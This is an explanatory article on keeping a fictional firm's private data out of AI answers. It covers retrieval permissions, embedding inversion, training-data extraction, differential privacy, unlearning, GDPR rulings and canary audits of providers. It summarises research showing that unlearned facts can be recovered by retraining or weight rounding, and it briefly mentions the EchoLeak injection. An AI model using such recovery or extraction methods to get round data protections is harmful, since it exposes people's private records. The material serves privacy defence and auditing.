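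The checks work only if the permissions are correct. If someone at Wexcombe once shared the payroll spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, the permissions allow Copilot to use it to answer any employee's question about pay. Before Copilot, the mistake did little harm because nobody knew where to look. Microsoft tells administrators to look for overshared sites and reduce accidental oversharing before they introduce Copilot. There are only weak figures on how common the problem is. Orchestry, which sells tools for managing SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, reports that only 13% of administrators could accurately describe how its default sharing links work. Orchestry also notes that a firm can keep a site out of Copilot's answers while letting staff open it directly, which is useful until someone corrects the permissions.

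The index needs as much protection as the files, because its vectors can reveal the original text. In 2023 John Morris and three colleagues trained a model to turn such vectors back into text, and it recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. A chunk of 1,000 tokens would be much harder to recover, but a name and a phone number are short. Retrieval shouldn't reveal one firm's records to other users of the same model if the provider keeps customers' data strictly separate, according to BayLfD's *AI in a nutshell 1*, a guide from Bavaria's data protection commissioner.

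### Weights have no access list

A model can't check permissions for facts in its weights. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, notes that roles and permissions can restrict access to a retrieval database, but that nobody can control which users get which information from the model itself. If Wexcombe trained one model on its purchasing and personnel files, a clerk could ask it about a colleague's sick leave. Wexcombe could train it to refuse, but again the refusal would only be probable.

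Researchers have extracted training text from models that were not meant to repeat it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came word for word from the training data. Some appeared in only one training document. They later found that models repeat more text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt includes more of it.

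For fine-tuned models, the risk depends on the kind of training. In the 2026 study of how much an adapter can memorise, supervised fine-tuning stored most of the planted secrets. Reinforcement learning seems to store far fewer. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen and colleagues put random ten-token strings into documents and trained 60 small models by reinforcement learning, half with the documents and half without. They tried to tell the two groups apart by the probability each model assigned to the strings. The test scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

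Training private facts into a model's weights makes them easy to extract, because the training is meant to make the model repeat them on request. The better the training works, the less skill a curious clerk needs to extract them.

One solution is a separate adapter for each group of staff. Wexcombe could train one on purchasing files and another on personnel files, and ordinary access control would decide which to load for each user. This is reliable because the decision happens outside the model. Ten adapters of CLIK's size would also take only about 400 MiB of storage. But permissions usually overlap, and ten groups allow 1,023 possible combinations of memberships. Someone who belongs to three groups needs either three adapters merged, which can lower accuracy, or a fourth trained on all three sets of files. If a document moves from one group to another, Wexcombe has to retrain both adapters,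 whereas with a retrieval system it would only have to change one entry in an access list.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. Let D be a set of training records and D′ the same set with one record removed. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

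and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. In the usual method, the algorithm computes each record's weight change separately, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

Suppose the castings contract is the only record that contains the renewal date. A model trained without it guesses the date correctly one time in 365. The inequality then limits the accuracy of a model trained with it to

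e^ε / 365 + δ

which is about 0.7% for ε = 1. The limit doesn't reach 100% until ε is about 5.9, the natural logarithm of 365. So any setting strong enough to hide the date from an attacker also hides it from the buyer who needs it. This makes differential privacy a poor way to teach a model individual private facts.

It is better suited to teaching a model what many records have in common, such as a firm's tone or the usual structure of its contracts. If a fact appears in k records, the factor in the bound grows from e^ε to e^(kε), so the model can learn widely repeated facts. Repeated personal information loses protection in the same way. If Marta Quill's extension is in the signature of 500 emails, protecting each email separately barely protects the extension, so the developer has to treat all her emails as one record. Likewise, if Wexcombe expands a contract into hundreds of generated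 passages, as Active Reading does, the developer has to treat the contract and all its passages as one record.

The noise also makes the model worse in general. In 2025, Google pretrained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, entirely with differential privacy. With ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, it was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Adding noise only while fine-tuning a good public model harms the model less, but the limit on learning the renewal date stays the same.

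### Removing a record from an index and from weights

The operator of a retrieval system can delete a record without changing the model. According to the German guidance, operators can find and delete individual entries in the vector database, so ordinary retention rules can apply to the system. However, copies may remain in back-ups, chat logs and generated summaries, just as a deleted ChatGPT memory can survive in the original chat. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published findings on how organisations handle deletion requests (EDPB, 2026). Some had trouble deleting data from back-ups, and some used weak anonymisation instead of deletion, according to Europrivacy's summary.

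A firm can be certain of removing a record from a model's weights only by retraining the model without it. Thomson's final training run cost just under $450,000, and most of that run built on the earlier training on the archive, so removing one archived document exactly would mean repeating nearly all of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally gives organisations a month to answer a deletion request. Retraining monthly to meet that deadline would cost more than $5 million a year.

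A firm can reduce this work by splitting its records among several adapters, because only the adapter trained on the record needs retraining. With 20 equal adapters, retraining one takes a twentieth of the work. The firm also has to track which generated passages came from each document.

"Unlearning" tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. A common version reduces

L = L_keep − λ L_forget

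where L_forget is the ordinary next-word loss on the text to be removed and L_keep is the loss on text the model should still handle well. Because of the minus sign, training makes the unwanted text less probable. Without L_keep, the loss on the unwanted text could grow without limit and ruin the model.

A model can stop producing a fact while its weights still hold it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several unlearning methods, then retrained the models on some of the removed facts and asked about others that couldn't be inferred from them. Accuracy on those other facts recovered to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to four bits, as people often do to save memory. Methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities had left 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove. After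 rounding, 83% of that knowledge was accessible, probably because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid the change.

Both of these require access to the weights, so unlearning may be enough to stop Wexcombe's staff from getting a fact in ordinary use. It is much weaker as a form of deletion, especially if the firm shares the weights. Even in ordinary use, it could miss part of a fact. Models seem to store "Marta Quill's extension is 4417" separately from "Extension 4417 belongs to Marta Quill", so removing one may leave the other. Newer methods may do better, but in October 2025 the German authorities still considered people's rights over their data in language models "largely unsolved".

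### When a model counts as personal data

Whether a person has a right to deletion from the weights depends on whether the model contains personal data. Ireland's regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board. In Opinion 28/2024, EDPB (2024) did not accept that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must be very unlikely to reveal that data, whether through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question. A model that Wexcombe had successfully trained on its staff directory would clearly fail this test, since it was trained to answer questions about staff.

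If a developer makes the data anonymous before deployment, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later use, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of the opinion. If the model still holds personal data that its developer processed unlawfully, a firm that uses it has to make its own assessment. According to the German guidance, connecting such a model to a retrieval system doesn't make its training lawful.

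The board adopted further guidelines in July 2026. Under those on anonymisation, data is safely anonymous if no one can use it to single out a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person, according to Europrivacy. Any other data needs more analysis. Whether data is anonymous can differ between organisations, as Malta's regulator, the IDPC, notes in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026). For example, "the buyer on extension 4417" identifies Marta Quill to anyone at Wexcombe but perhaps not to a stranger. Under separate draft guidelines on web scraping, measures against memorisation count in a developer's favor, Reed Smith reports. Both texts went out for public consultation and may still change.

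Retrieval also raises legal problems. The German authorities say that a firm needs a legal basis to turn personal data into vectors, and that a model may combine a retrieved record with what it already holds about the same person without anyone noticing. They also advise against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources. Following that advice would have prevented EchoLeak, but it is hard to follow with an inbox, which is full of such documents.

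For the castings contract, Wexcombe would have to rely on its confidentiality clauses instead. If a clause required a partner to destroy its copies, a partner that had trained a model on the contract would face the same difficulty as with a deletion request.

### Catching a provider that trains on retrieved text

Microsoft has said it doesn't train its foundation models on Copilot's prompts, answers or retrieved data. *Behavioral Canaries* describes a test that could check such a promise. The auditor plants a marker in documents, tells the model to insert an odd pattern, such as a string of capital letters, whenever the marker is present, and rewards answers that contain the pattern.

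Later the auditor compares new documents with and without the marker, and averages the difference

s = log p(m | d with marker, q, y) − log p(m | d, q, y)

Here m is the pattern, d the document, q the question and y the start of the answer. In one of the two sets of experiments, s was about 0.08 for models trained on the documents, so the marker made the pattern only about 8% more probable. This effect is too small to notice in a single answer, so the test has to average over many.

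The 67% detection rate, at 10% false alarms, has an uncertainty range from 33% to 77%. An accusation would be right 87% of the time in the experiment because half of the simulated providers broke their promise. If only one real provider in 20 did, it would be right just

0.67 × 0.05 / (0.67 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 26%

of the time. The test could therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a breach.

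The audit also needs a lot of planted material. The signal weakened when planted examples fell from 1% of the training data to 0.5%, and almost disappeared at 0.1%. Chen and colleagues cite older training sets of 31,000 and 144,000 rated conversations, where 1% would be 310 and 1,440 conversations. Current providers may use far more, and they may filter out odd-looking examples. The experiments used models with at most about 2 billion weights. The auditor also needs to see the model's token probabilities, which some programming interfaces provide but ordinary chat windows do not. Without them, an auditor must repeat the same questions many times and count how often the pattern appears.

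Wexcombe could check more easily for ordinary next-word training by adding an invented supplier with an invented phone number to its files. If a later public model gave that number with no documents in its context, someone had almost certainly trained on the files or on a leaked copy. A wrong answer would prove little, because models often fail to learn a fact that appears only once.
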